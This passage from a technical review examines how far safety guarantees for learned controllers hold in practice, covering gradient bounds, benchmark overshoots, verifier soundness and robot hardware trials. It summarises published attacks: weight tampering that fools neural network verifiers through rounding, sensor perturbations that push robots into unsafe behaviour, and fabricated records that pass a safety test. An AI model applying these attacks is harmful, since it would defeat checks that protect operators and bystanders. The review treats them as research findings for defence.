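where n is the number of controllers. With 100 controllers, c = 1, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this is 10,000 × 0.5^κ. The true change cannot exceed 20, because each occupancy measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and two of them can differ by at most the sum of both. The table compares the bound with the number of controllers, including itself, that a centrally placed controller would have to watch.

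| κ | Bound on the change (true maximum 20) | Watched in a line of 100 | Watched on a 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 312.5 | 11 | 59 |
| 9 | 19.5 | 19 | 99 |
| 14 | 0.61 | 29 | 100 |

At κ = 5, the bound is more than 15 times the largest possible change. It first drops below that maximum at κ = 9 and falls below 1 at κ = 14. By then, a central controller on the grid observes the whole network, so truncation does not reduce what it has to observe.

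The bound is more useful in larger networks, because doubling the number of controllers adds only one link to the required observation radius κ. For a million controllers on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, κ = 27 brings the bound below 1, and a controller near the center must observe about 1,500 others.

The bound is loose because the proof sums all the controllers' policy errors, lets them accumulate over time, and applies the total to each controller separately. Local policies may therefore perform much better than the bound implies. The proposition is a reason to search only among local policies. The algorithm then estimates each constraint from rollouts of the local policy itself, so a loose bound does not cause safety violations to be missed. There is still no assurance that some local policy performs nearly as well as one that uses the state of the whole network.

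### Real networks

Ying and colleagues give radio signals as a real example of decay, saying that signal strength falls exponentially with distance. Walls and other absorbing obstacles can cause exponential decay, but in open space the power falls with the square of the distance, which is slower than any exponential. In either case, signal strength is only indirect evidence of how much one transmitter affects another's next state.

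Influence does not fade with distance when controllers share a physical quantity. For example, oscillations run across the European grid. The theorems also assume that, given the present state and actions, chance affects each controller independently. A shared cause can violate this assumption, as when a heat wave raises electricity demand in every district at once.

A simplified model can also leave out how problems spread. In the traffic example by Qu, Wierman and Li, each road holds a limited number of vehicles, and any that arrive at a full road disappear from the model. On a real street they would block the junction behind them, and the jam could spread backwards from one junction to the next. Qu, Wierman and Li present the example as a simple version that ignores such details, but anyone who deployed a controller based on it would have to add them.

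### What the experiments tested

Ying and colleagues tested their method in three simulations. In the first, ten controllers stand in a line, and each one's next state depends on its own action and the state of the controller after it. A middle controller's action can change its probability of reaching state 1 from 0 to 1, an influence of 2, and its neighbour's state can change that probability from 0.8 to 1, an influence of 0.4. The total is above 2.4. Assumption 3.2 limits the total to 2.02 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, so the test system breaks the assumption.

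The second simulation, with 25 users of a wireless network, very probably violates the assumption too. A user's queue of packets largely determines its next queue, so its influence on itself is 2. A neighbour that transmits to the same access point blocks a packet that would otherwise have had probability q of getting through, which adds at least 2q. At a discount factor of 0.99, the assumption fails unless q is below about 1%, and the researchers generated these success probabilities at random. The third simulation is Pistonball, a physics game in which a row of pistons rolls a ball from right to left.

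Short-range communication (small κ) worked well in all three experiments. In the line, κ = 1 did about as well as κ = 5, while controllers with no communication violated constraints more often during training. On the wireless network, κ = 1 clearly beat κ = 0. In Pistonball, κ = 2 and κ = 3 gave the best results, although a larger κ generally slowed learning because each controller had more inputs to process.

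The team also compared its method with MAPPO-Lagrangian, an existing algorithm that uses information from the whole network. On the wireless network, total constraint violation was 0.19 for the new method and 0.40 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Two versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian restricted to local information had violations of 1.19 and 1.58. These results support the algorithm, but at best they belong under "kept without the proof", because violations were low but not zero and at least one test system does not meet the theorem's assumption. The constraints were also mild, requiring varied or predictable behaviour, keeping pistons low or discouraging unnecessary transmissions.

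None of these tests measured decay itself. An operator could measure it by slightly disturbing one controller, in a simulator or during a planned test, and recording the response one link away, two links away and so on. M is a worst case over all states and actions, so such measurements can refute Assumption 3.2 but cannot confirm it. They are most informative when the network is under stress, because a nearly overloaded line can pass on a disturbance that it would absorb under light load.

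## Checking exact gradients and sample sizes

The decay property lets a controller ignore its distant neighbours, but it still has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of rollouts to improve its own policy. An auditor therefore needs to know how inaccurate those estimates are and how many rollouts the proof requires.

### How learners estimate a gradient

A policy network contains thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. The policy gradient measures how fast the expected reward or cost changes as each parameter increases. The learner can estimate this gradient without knowing the dynamics. For each action in a rollout, it calculates which small parameter changes would have made that action more likely. It multiplies those changes by the rollout's total reward and averages the results over many rollouts.

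Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left, which earns 1, or on the right, which earns 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability of going left to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 the two sides are equally likely. At that point, a rollout on the left gives a gradient estimate of 0.5, and one on the right gives 0. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, so the estimate is unbiased. But each rollout is off by 0.25, and averaging 625 of them brings the typical error down to only 0.01. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce this noise without adding bias. With a baseline of 0.5, every rollout in the example gives exactly 0.25.

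Many practical algorithms add some bias to reduce noise. A learned critic is a second network that predicts future reward, and its predictions replace some of the rewards observed in the rollout. If the critic predicts 0.8 for the left side instead of 1, the estimated gradient is 0.2, however many rollouts the learner collects.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, also reuses its data. In their robot experiments, Mestres and colleagues take 20 optimizer steps on each batch of rollouts, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. PPO clips its objective to keep the new policy similar to the old one. Once an update has raised the probability of a good action by more than, say, 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the objective. Clipping makes training more stable, but the learner follows the gradient of the clipped objective instead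 of the true one.

Safety mechanisms can also bias the gradient. If a recovery controller takes over whenever a walking robot starts to lose its balance, the rollouts contain actions that the policy did not choose. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias by adjusting the policy only for the steps on which it acted, while still counting the reward from the whole rollout. In three simulated walking tasks, the full method had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than ordinary PPO, although much of that difference may come from the recovery controller. The corrected gradient describes the policy and the recovery controller together, so the result carries over most directly if the controller stays in place after training.

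### Exact and sampled convergence rates

Ying and colleagues prove one theorem for exact gradients and another for gradients estimated from rollouts. With exact gradients, the error after T updates shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/3), so reducing it to a tenth takes about 32 times as many updates. With estimated gradients, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to ε^(−3.5), apart from logarithmic factors, so the same reduction takes about 3,200 times as many samples. The extra factor of 100 arises because each update also needs 100 times as many rollouts.

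The error here measures how far the policy and the penalty weights are from a point where small changes no longer help. Both theorems guarantee only that at least one of the T policies comes close to such a point, with some added inaccuracy from ignoring distant controllers. They do not limit safety violations along the way.

### What constrained policy optimization promises

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) comes with a stronger promise, because the overshoot bound by Achiam and colleagues covers every policy during training. If each update solves its optimization problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost is at most

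d + √(2η) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where d is the cost limit and η limits how much the policy may change in one update. In this formula, ε is the largest change in expected future cost, from any state, that results from letting the new policy choose one action. With η = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, an update could overshoot the limit by 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules nothing out.

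The program also does not solve the optimization problem exactly. For each update, it takes these steps:

1. It estimates the cost and the gradients from rollouts of the current policy.
2. It replaces the cost with a straight-line approximation and the measure of policy change with a quadratic one.
3. It solves the simplified problem approximately, because inverting a matrix with one row per parameter would take too long.
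4. It shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit.
5. If no permitted step would satisfy the limit, it takes one that only reduces the cost.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) identifies sampling, approximations and matrix inversion as sources of error. The check in step 4 cannot catch all of these errors because it uses the same rollouts. Achiam and colleagues expected some violations and added a margin by also penalizing the policy for the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their simulated tasks, the cost then stayed close to its limit.

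### Why Lagrangian methods overshoot

Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward, have weaker theoretical guarantees. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the final policy, after training converges, is guaranteed to meet the constraint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a "learned price of constraint violation".

The weight on the cost responds late. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost is 35 for ten updates, and each update raises the weight by 0.01 per unit of excess. The weight rises by 1 and is still that high when the cost returns to 25. The policy then becomes too cautious, the weight falls, and the cost can rise above the limit again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings by making the weight also respond to the current excess and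 to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still found frequent violations with both the classical method and the PID version, and cut violations by up to 74% with a different controller for the weight.

### Benchmark results since 2019

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, let researchers compare these methods on equal terms. Its robots drive or walk to goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. The standard limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) still uses a limit of 25.

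The first results contradicted those of Achiam and colleagues. CPO exceeded its limit on almost all of the 18 tasks, while Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within theirs. The tests left out CPO's extra margin, which put CPO at a disadvantage. CPO also earned 78% as much reward as unconstrained PPO, compared with 24% and 33% for the two Lagrangian methods.

More recent results are closer to the limit. *KFCPO* (2025), which presents a faster method related to CPO, reports that CPO exceeded the limit by 12% on one navigation task. In *CRAX* (2026), four constrained methods were run on one group of six task settings, and eight of the 24 average costs were above 25.

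| Benchmark | Method | Average cost at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 2019, 18 tasks | CPO | 59% of unconstrained PPO's excess over the limit remained |
| Safety Gym, 2019, 18 tasks | Two Lagrangian methods | 1.8% and 2.6% of the excess remained |
| *KFCPO*, 2025, one task | CPO | 28.05 |
| *KFCPO*, 2025, one task | KFCPO | 21.46 |
| *CRAX*, 2026, six settings | PPO with Stooke and colleagues' weight control | 23.4 to 26.1, above 25 in three settings |
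| *CRAX*, 2026, six settings | Three other constrained methods | 20.8 to 26.6, above 25 in five of 18 results |

Small overshoots are to be expected, because these algorithms push the cost up to the limit whenever that increases reward, and random variation then puts some results slightly above it. An engineer who needs an average cost below 25 can train with a limit of 22.

Some episodes can also have much higher costs than the average. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs for a simulated car during training. CPO's average was 16.75, well under 25, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 53 or more, and one in a hundred reached about 73.

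Results can be far worse outside this family of benchmarks. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a Lagrangian method on tasks in which the learner also decides how long to wait before its next action. The best saved policies had hard-violation rates of 7.95% on a pendulum and 35.40% on a quadrotor. By the end of training, these rates had risen to 43.49% and 59.35%. The final pendulum rate had a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points, so some training runs must have had rates near 100% and others near zero. A version that overrode unsafe decisions had no violations.

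### A gradient update with a safety condition

Mestres and colleagues' algorithm, RSGF-RL, starts from the direction that improves reward fastest and changes it only as much as safety requires. Let V be the expected cost measured from its limit, so that V is negative when the policy is safe. The chosen direction ξ must satisfy

α·V + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)·|ξ|² ≤ 0

where ∇V·ξ is the rate at which the cost rises in that direction, and α and β are positive constants that the designer chooses. The last term discourages long steps, for which the gradient is a poor guide. If the estimates are exact and the step size h is small enough, each update leaves V at or below (1 − αh)·V. This is the barrier-function condition from the cart example, applied to a policy's parameters instead of a cart's position. In the drone experiment, α was 0.1 and h was 0.15, so with exact estimates one update could use up at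 most 1.5% of the remaining room below the limit.

In practice, the algorithm computes an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if the update satisfies the condition. Otherwise, it uses the closest direction that does, or one that just reduces the cost if no direction satisfies the condition.

With estimated gradients, the cost can exceed its limit by up to the following margin:

v + ε + (√m · g + ε)² / (2α(β − L·h))

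Here v is the bias in the cost estimate, g is the bias in each component of the gradient, m is the number of parameters, ε is the allowance for sampling error and L limits how fast the gradient changes. Small biases add up across parameters. With the drone's settings, 100,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, the margin is at least 0.15 without bias. A bias of 0.001 in every component of the gradient raises it to at least 0.97. Since an unsafe step adds about 1 to the cost, a margin of 0.97 is equivalent to nearly one extra unsafe step per episode on average.

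The humanoid experiments used a much smaller α, 0.00002. Even without bias, this makes the margin more than 250, while the discounted cost cannot exceed about 100. A policy that starts out safe can approach this margin only slowly. But an untrained humanoid usually falls over, and with a margin this large, the theorem guarantees no improvement for an unsafe starting policy.

### The humanoid and drone trials

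The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, lean no more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and keep its centre of pressure between its points of contact with the ground. It had to stay above 0.4 metres when squatting and, by the end of training, below 0.2 metres when crawling.

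Over five training runs per task, RSGF-RL violated these constraints much less often than PPO trained on the same reward. On the squatting task, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and very similar reward to PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only when the researchers chose the right penalty weight, which varied greatly between tasks.

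The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to reach a target that moved every five seconds and avoid obstacles, some of which flew towards it. In simulation, RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and earned about as much reward as PPO, which had more violations despite its safety penalties. Raising those penalties made PPO's training unstable.

The learned policies then ran successfully on the real robots without further training. The team documents these runs with photographs and videos but does not give the number of trials or a violation rate.

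Besides using too few rollouts and too large a step size, the experiments depart from the theorems in three other ways that Mestres and colleagues acknowledge:

- The learned critics, the repeated optimizer steps and a simplified treatment of discounting all add bias.
- The height limit for crawling fell from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, whereas the analysis assumes a fixed constraint.
- The policies draw their actions from bell-shaped distributions without a maximum, so the gradient estimates have no upper bound. Cutting off extreme actions and observations would fix this, and the team says it makes no difference to performance if the cut-off is high enough.

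Some of the bias also comes from the training procedure. For squatting and crawling, each simulated robot ran for only 24 steps, or 0.48 seconds, between updates. The program ignored any cost after those steps when it calculated the gradient of the safety cost. If a robot stumbled near the end of a segment and dropped below the height limit half a second later, the violation did not count against the action that caused it.

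Meeting the cost limit also doesn't guarantee the intended level of safety. The team wanted to limit the probability of a violation to 10% per episode for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. Training on that probability directly tended to stall, so the team limited a discounted cost instead. It proved that meeting the cost limit also bounds the probability, but the bound is the target multiplied by the average of 1/γᵗ over the episode. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes with γ = 0.99, this factor is about 30, which turns 10% into 300%. For the drone's 1,000-step episodes, it is about 2,300. Both bounds exceed 100%, so neither limits the probability. The factors are so large because discounting gives little weight to violations late in an episode.

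### How many rollouts the proof requires

The theorem's minimum number of rollouts per update depends mainly on the gradient:

N ≥ 2 · m · B² · ln(4m/δ̄) / ε²

where B is the largest value that any component of the gradient can take in one rollout. Take 100,000 parameters, B = 1 and ε = 0.1. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, the chance of failure per update, δ̄, must be 0.00001. The logarithm is then about 24.4, and N is about 490 million. With ten-second episodes, a single robot would need roughly 155 years for one update.

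These assumptions are reasonable. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters between its hidden layers alone. Its training used 4,096 simulated robots, which together gathered about 33 minutes of experience per update. The whole training run had about 590 million time steps, not many more than the number of complete episodes the theorem requires for one update.

The required number of rollouts is large mostly because there are 100,000 parameters. To keep the error of the whole gradient below 0.1, the proof keeps the error of each component below about 0.0003. Estimating the cost alone to within 0.1 would take only about 2,600 rollouts if no rollout's cost exceeded 1.

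The bound is also pessimistic, because it allows every component to be as large as 1 in the same rollout. If the length of the whole gradient never exceeded 1, a standard inequality for vectors would reduce the requirement to about 10,000 rollouts, or 29 hours of experience. Engineers can enforce this limit by shortening long gradients, but that adds bias, which the margin has to cover. The 155-year figure comes from this particular proof, and a better proof might require far less experience. Until someone supplies one, the theorem gives no assurance for a training run of realistic size.

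### Using the theorem as a design rule

The mathematics still led to a useful design principle for correcting PPO's updates, and comparisons in simulation indicate that the correction works. The result would be just as useful without a proof of the theorem. A well-chosen penalty was about as safe on the squatting task, so the correction's main practical advantage is that engineers do not have to search for a penalty weight.

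Evidence about the deployed policy has to come from tests, because even with enough rollouts, the theorem would describe the policy's average cost in the simulator, and the real robot has different dynamics. The policy no longer changes after training, so testers can measure its violation rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that the drone meets its 5% target, they would need 59 flights in a row without a violation, about ten minutes of flying in total. The result would apply only to similar obstacles and conditions.

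The unmet guarantee also matters less during training in simulation, because a simulated fall does no damage. On a real machine, violations during training cause harm that testing the finished policy comes too late to prevent. Engineers who train on hardware therefore need protection that does not depend on an accurate gradient, such as a run-time filter with a well-tested model or a reliable recovery controller.

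## Checking the running software and resistance to attack

A safety proof usually treats a policy network as an exact mathematical function, but the deployed program rounds its numbers and relies on sensor readings and training data that may be wrong. Rounding alone rarely does harm, but an attacker who can tamper with the network, its sensors or its data can make the system unsafe even if every step of the proof is correct.

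### How rounding changes a network

Most neural networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this format 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000, because the numbers it can represent near 100,000,000 are eight apart. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order therefore gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A network computes thousands of sums, and a graphics processor may split them up and combine the parts in a different order from one run to the next.

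Rounding can also break simple mathematical properties. The softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the function's 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and a slightly smaller value at x = 15.000003.

Rounding errors are tiny compared with errors in the model. For the cart that starts braking 12.5 metres from a wall, 32-bit rounding changes the distance by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, while the wrong brake model left it 4.1 metres short. Rounding matters mainly when a guarantee has almost no margin, or when someone has deliberately made the errors grow.

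### What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a given range. Researchers mostly test verifiers on image classifiers, where the property is that no small change to a picture alters its label. For a driving policy, the property might be that no small error in the measured distance makes the car accelerate instead of brake.

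A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which requires those properties to hold for the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which requires them to hold for the network as it runs, with the precision and order of operations of the actual hardware and software.

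Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already shown that rounding could invalidate a verifier's results. They ran image classifiers using five standard implementations on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Starting from 64 pictures, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier only just reported the network as robust, then searched for a nearby picture that the implementation labelled differently. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of picture and implementation. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

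The verifier in that study made rounding errors of its own. Other verifiers avoid this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounding the limits outwards, so that the exact value always lies between them. Szász and colleagues proved that the deployed output can still fall outside these limits if the order in which the machine adds numbers is unknown or varies. In the sum above, a verifier that adds the large numbers first correctly gets exactly 1, but a machine that adds from left to right gets 0. The limits are reliable if the machine always uses the same order and precision and the verifier follows them.

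### Eight verifiers, all misled

Szász and colleagues tested eight well-known verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations. They altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and mislabelled almost everything in others. With the same software library on a graphics card, one altered network labelled 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

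All ten configurations missed a fault that depended on numerical precision. Of three faults that depended on the order of operations, all ten found the easiest, four found the intermediate one, and none found the hardest. The researchers attribute the four intermediate finds to luck. The hardest fault never appeared in the eight environments the team tried, so it was only theoretical there, but the precision fault did appear when the network ran. These proofs belong under "not applicable" because they concern a different function from the one the machine computes.

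The attack requires control of the network's weights, which a supplier might have. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that the danger is much smaller for a team that trains its own network. Murray tested a formally verified program that certifies images using a limit on how steeply the network's output can change. A search on three ordinary networks found no false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. The false certificates Murray found involved perturbations no larger than about two millionths.

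Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On a set of small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. The program could not distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it did not check the rounding.

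### Making the proof cover the program

Murray accounts for rounding by calculating the most it could change the result for any input in the range and requiring that much extra margin. This bound holds for any order of addition, so it also covers machines that add numbers in a varying order. The share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on the digit classifier. On the colour photographs it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although comparing the network with a 64-bit version before deployment raised it to 32.95%. Each check takes milliseconds on a laptop.

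The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic and excludes smooth activation functions such as tanh, which many control policies use. A computer has checked the theory, including proofs that Murray developed with generative AI, but only for numbers added in sequence. The extension to other orders of addition relies on a textbook result. The certifier is a Python program that has not been verified.

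Engineers can also remove the variation instead of bounding it. Integers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the available memory. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest restricting a network's weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps, though they note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks. Engineers can also use software that always performs operations in the same order, but according to *TAO* (2025), such software is considerably slower and harder to build. *TAO* instead accepts any result within a calculated tolerance, so a safety proof would have to hold for every result within that tolerance.

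The most direct approach is to verify the code. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, about as many as the humanoid's squatting policy, but the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even a correct verdict on C code does not cover the compiler, which turns the code into the program that the machine runs. None of these methods covers timing, such as the delay before a safety filter responds.

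### Attacks on what a policy observes

A program that computes every action correctly can still be unsafe if its observations are false. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked simulated robots that had learned to respect a cost limit. One was a car that earned reward for driving fast and incurred costs for speeding or crossing a boundary. Without an attack, its cost averaged 0.16 per episode. When the attacker could change each observed number by up to 0.05, the average rose to 184.

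The car's reward rose too, from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the reward would see nothing wrong. One of the attacks chose the false observations that would earn the policy the most reward, and it did as much damage as an attack that aimed to maximise cost. This is because an optimal safe policy already earns as much reward as the cost limit allows, so anything that makes it earn more must also push its cost over the limit.

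These attacks used the policy's own networks, but the attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) needed only recordings of safe behaviour and an environment in which to practise the task. In simulation, it caused more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size. The researchers also tried it on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track.

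| Change to the robot's observations | Largest change to each number | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Attack based on recordings | 0.1 | 17 of 19 |
| Attack with access to the policy's gradients | 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0 of 9 |
| Attack with access to the policy's gradients | 0.2 | 9 of 9 |

The attacker changed the numbers that the software had produced by encoding the camera image. The trial therefore shows what could happen if someone broke into the perception software, but it does not show whether an attacker could do the same by placing objects in front of the camera.

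Training against attacks helps, but the evidence on which method works best is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained policies on observations that an attacker had altered. On the driving task, this kept the average cost under attack at or below 0.04, with about 10% less reward. Fan and colleagues later attacked policies that Liu's team had released, using perturbations of up to 0.1. On one drone task, the policies trained on altered observations had costs of 108 to 259, compared with 66 for the undefended policy. Policies trained to keep their actions steady when observations changed did better, although Liu and colleagues had found this defence weaker. The results may differ because Liu's team tested each defence at the perturbation size used in training, 0.05 or less, and a policy may have no protection beyond that size. *TCRL* (2026) proposes a defence against perturbations that are linked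 from one step to the next.

### Why an attacker defeats a probability

Random noise did little harm to the robot because random errors mostly cancel out. The robot's policy observes 130 numbers. If its steering depended equally on all of them and each had a random error of up to 0.1 in either direction, the errors would typically add up to about 0.66. Noise would practically never push every number in the harmful direction, but an attacker can, for a total error of 13, about 20 times as much.

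A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ may not hold under attack, because the probability describes how often bad cases occur by chance. If one in a million patterns of sensor error makes a robot swerve, random errors will cause a swerve about once in a million steps, but an attacker who knows the pattern can produce it whenever it would do the most harm. Millions of hours of safe operation under ordinary conditions are therefore no evidence that the robot is safe under attack.

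A guarantee against an attacker has to hold for every perturbation up to a given size. Liu and colleagues prove one for policies that choose their actions partly at random. If each unsafe step costs 1, the expected cost under attack is at most

d + 2q · (1/(1 − γ) + 4γq/(1 − γ)²) · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where d and γ are the cost limit and discount factor as before, p is the largest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step, and q is the most that a perturbation can change the probability of any group of actions. With γ = 0.99 and q = 5%, the bound exceeds the limit by more than 20,000, although the discounted cost can never be above 100. To keep the excess below 1, q would have to be about 0.005%. A policy without randomness fares worse still, since any change in its action makes q equal to 100%.

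Run-time filters can give a more useful bound. If the cart's distance sensor is never wrong by more than half a metre, keeping an extra half metre of clearance covers errors from both faults and attacks. Engineers need a reason to believe that an attacker cannot exceed this limit, such as a second, independent sensor that would reveal a larger error.

### Fabricated training data

Attackers can also target the data used in a high-confidence safety test. Seldonian algorithms, which include such a test, replace the current policy only if past records show with high confidence that the new one is at least as good. Like the method of Tangri and Calliess, the test gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce.

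Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added fabricated records to 1,500 genuine ones. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the current policy scored about 0.218 and the new one 0.145, so the safety test should almost always have rejected the new policy. With 49 fabricated records, the test almost always accepted the new policy. For a variant of the test that rescales the weights, one fabricated record was enough. That variant is more accurate in ordinary use, but it never had a complete proof.

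The number 49 follows from the test's formula. The test subtracts a safety margin of b · √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the average weighted score, where n is the number of records and b is the highest weighted score a record can have. At 95% confidence and with about 1,550 records, the margin is 3.1% of b. Each fabricated record can score b, so they outweigh the margin once they exceed about 3.1% of the data, which happens at the 49th. A simple navigation task gave the same number.

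Similar tests have since been used in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies one to a sample of prompts. The test does not require knowing how prompts are distributed, but the sample must actually be drawn from that distribution.

Ozisik and Thomas propose a defence called Panacea, which caps the weight of every record. In the diabetes simulator, a strict cap raised the number of fabricated records needed to mislead the rescaled test from one to 65. Panacea's guarantee requires the user to specify the largest number of corrupt records the data could contain. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating this number from known error rates in data processing, but those rates describe accidents, and an attacker can add more corrupt records than accidents would produce.

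## Robots: hardware trials of methods with guarantees

Most hardware trials of methods with safety theorems have gone well, but the program run on the robot has usually differed from the one the theorem covers. Slow updates, model error and sensor delay act together on a real machine, so a trial can reveal failures that do not appear in simulation.

### A drone filter that ran six times a second

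The theory behind many barrier-function filters is in continuous time and assumes that the filter corrects the action at every instant. In practice, a computer corrects the action only at intervals, and the machine holds each command until the next one. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates on a small Crazyflie drone how this difference can cause problems.

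The filter had to stop the drone from sinking to the floor. The drone moved only up and down, so its height z and vertical speed v described its state. The barrier function was

h = 1 − 1.31 · (z − 1.125)² − 4v²

At zero speed, h is positive for heights between about 0.25 and 2 metres. The highest speed it allows is 0.5 metres per second, at the middle of that range.

Thrust affects h only by changing the speed, and the last term barely changes with speed when v is near zero. At exactly zero, thrust has no immediate effect on h, so the filter lets any command through. The definition of a control barrier function rules this out by requiring the action to affect h immediately in every state, but engineers can easily overlook that requirement. In continuous time, the filter would start working again as soon as the drone moved, but the real filter updated only every 0.167 seconds, so a bad command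 could last that long.

In the experiment, the drone hovered at 1.25 metres until a deliberately unsafe controller cut the thrust to 5% below the drone's weight. With the standard filter, the thrust jumped rapidly between 14% below and 37% above the hovering level, an effect called chattering, and the drone left the safe set. In the drone's model, 37% extra thrust for 0.167 seconds changes the speed by about 0.6 metres per second, more than the safe set allows at any height.

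Brunke and colleagues tried three repairs:

- **A penalty.** Near the states where thrust has little effect on h, the filter favours a backup command, which here was hovering thrust. The chattering shrank to between 0.16% below and 2% above the hovering level, and the drone stayed inside the safe set.
- **A rotated safe set.** Rotating the set by 30 degrees moved the problem states to places where the original controller was harmless. The drone neither chattered nor left the set. Engineers have to verify the rotated function again, because the rotation can invalidate it.
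- **Straight edges.** Five straight limits replaced the ellipse, chosen so that thrust always affects each of them. The chattering disappeared, but the drone briefly crossed the edge of the new, smaller set. It stayed inside the original one.

Brunke and colleagues suggest that either a mismatch between the model and the drone or the slow updates could have caused the last violation. The same repair had no violations in their simulation, but the simulation had both a perfect model and 1,000 updates a second, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Flying the drone again with faster updates could help separate them.

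The guarantees for the standard filter and the straight-edge repair count as "broken". Those for the other two repairs count as "kept without the proof", because the continuous-time theorem does not cover a filter that runs six times a second. The evidence is one plotted flight per version.

### Joint limits on an arm and a humanoid

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that can be added to any trained policy. The filter limits the position, speed and torque of each joint and keeps the robot's parts from hitting each other. In theory, the robot never breaks a limit if it accelerates exactly as commanded and the filter can always find a permitted action.

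A second version of the guarantee allows for unexpected forces. If these never change a joint's acceleration by more than δ, the joint's speed exceeds its limit by at most δ/λ, where λ sets how early the filter starts to slow the joint. With δ at 1 radian per second squared and λ at 10 per second, the excess is at most 0.1 radians per second.

With the filter, there were no violations in simulation, and it eliminated them on a real Kinova arm with seven joints. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, a policy trained with a safe-learning method broke a limit 10.04 times a second without the filter. The filter reduced this by 92%, but the robot still broke a limit 0.80 times a second. These were the robot's own mechanical limits, and breaking them did not necessarily make it fall.

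Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to model error. Their filter estimates outside forces from the robot's motion, and the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. The H1 has no force sensors, so the team inferred the load on each foot from the torque at the knee.

The ideal guarantee therefore failed on the humanoid. The version with an error term may have held, but checking this requires a value for δ, and the team chose the filter's settings and margins by experiment. For the same reason, the arm's record of no violations counts as "kept without the proof".

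Engineers can measure the error in a safety filter's model on the robot itself. *Safety Filtering While Training* describes a 2024 trial in which a Crazyflie drone flew a figure of eight and researchers fitted the filter's model to data from real flights. The largest model error was 0.1267, significantly higher than in simulation, so a margin based on the simulated flights would have been too small.

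### Learning on a real race car

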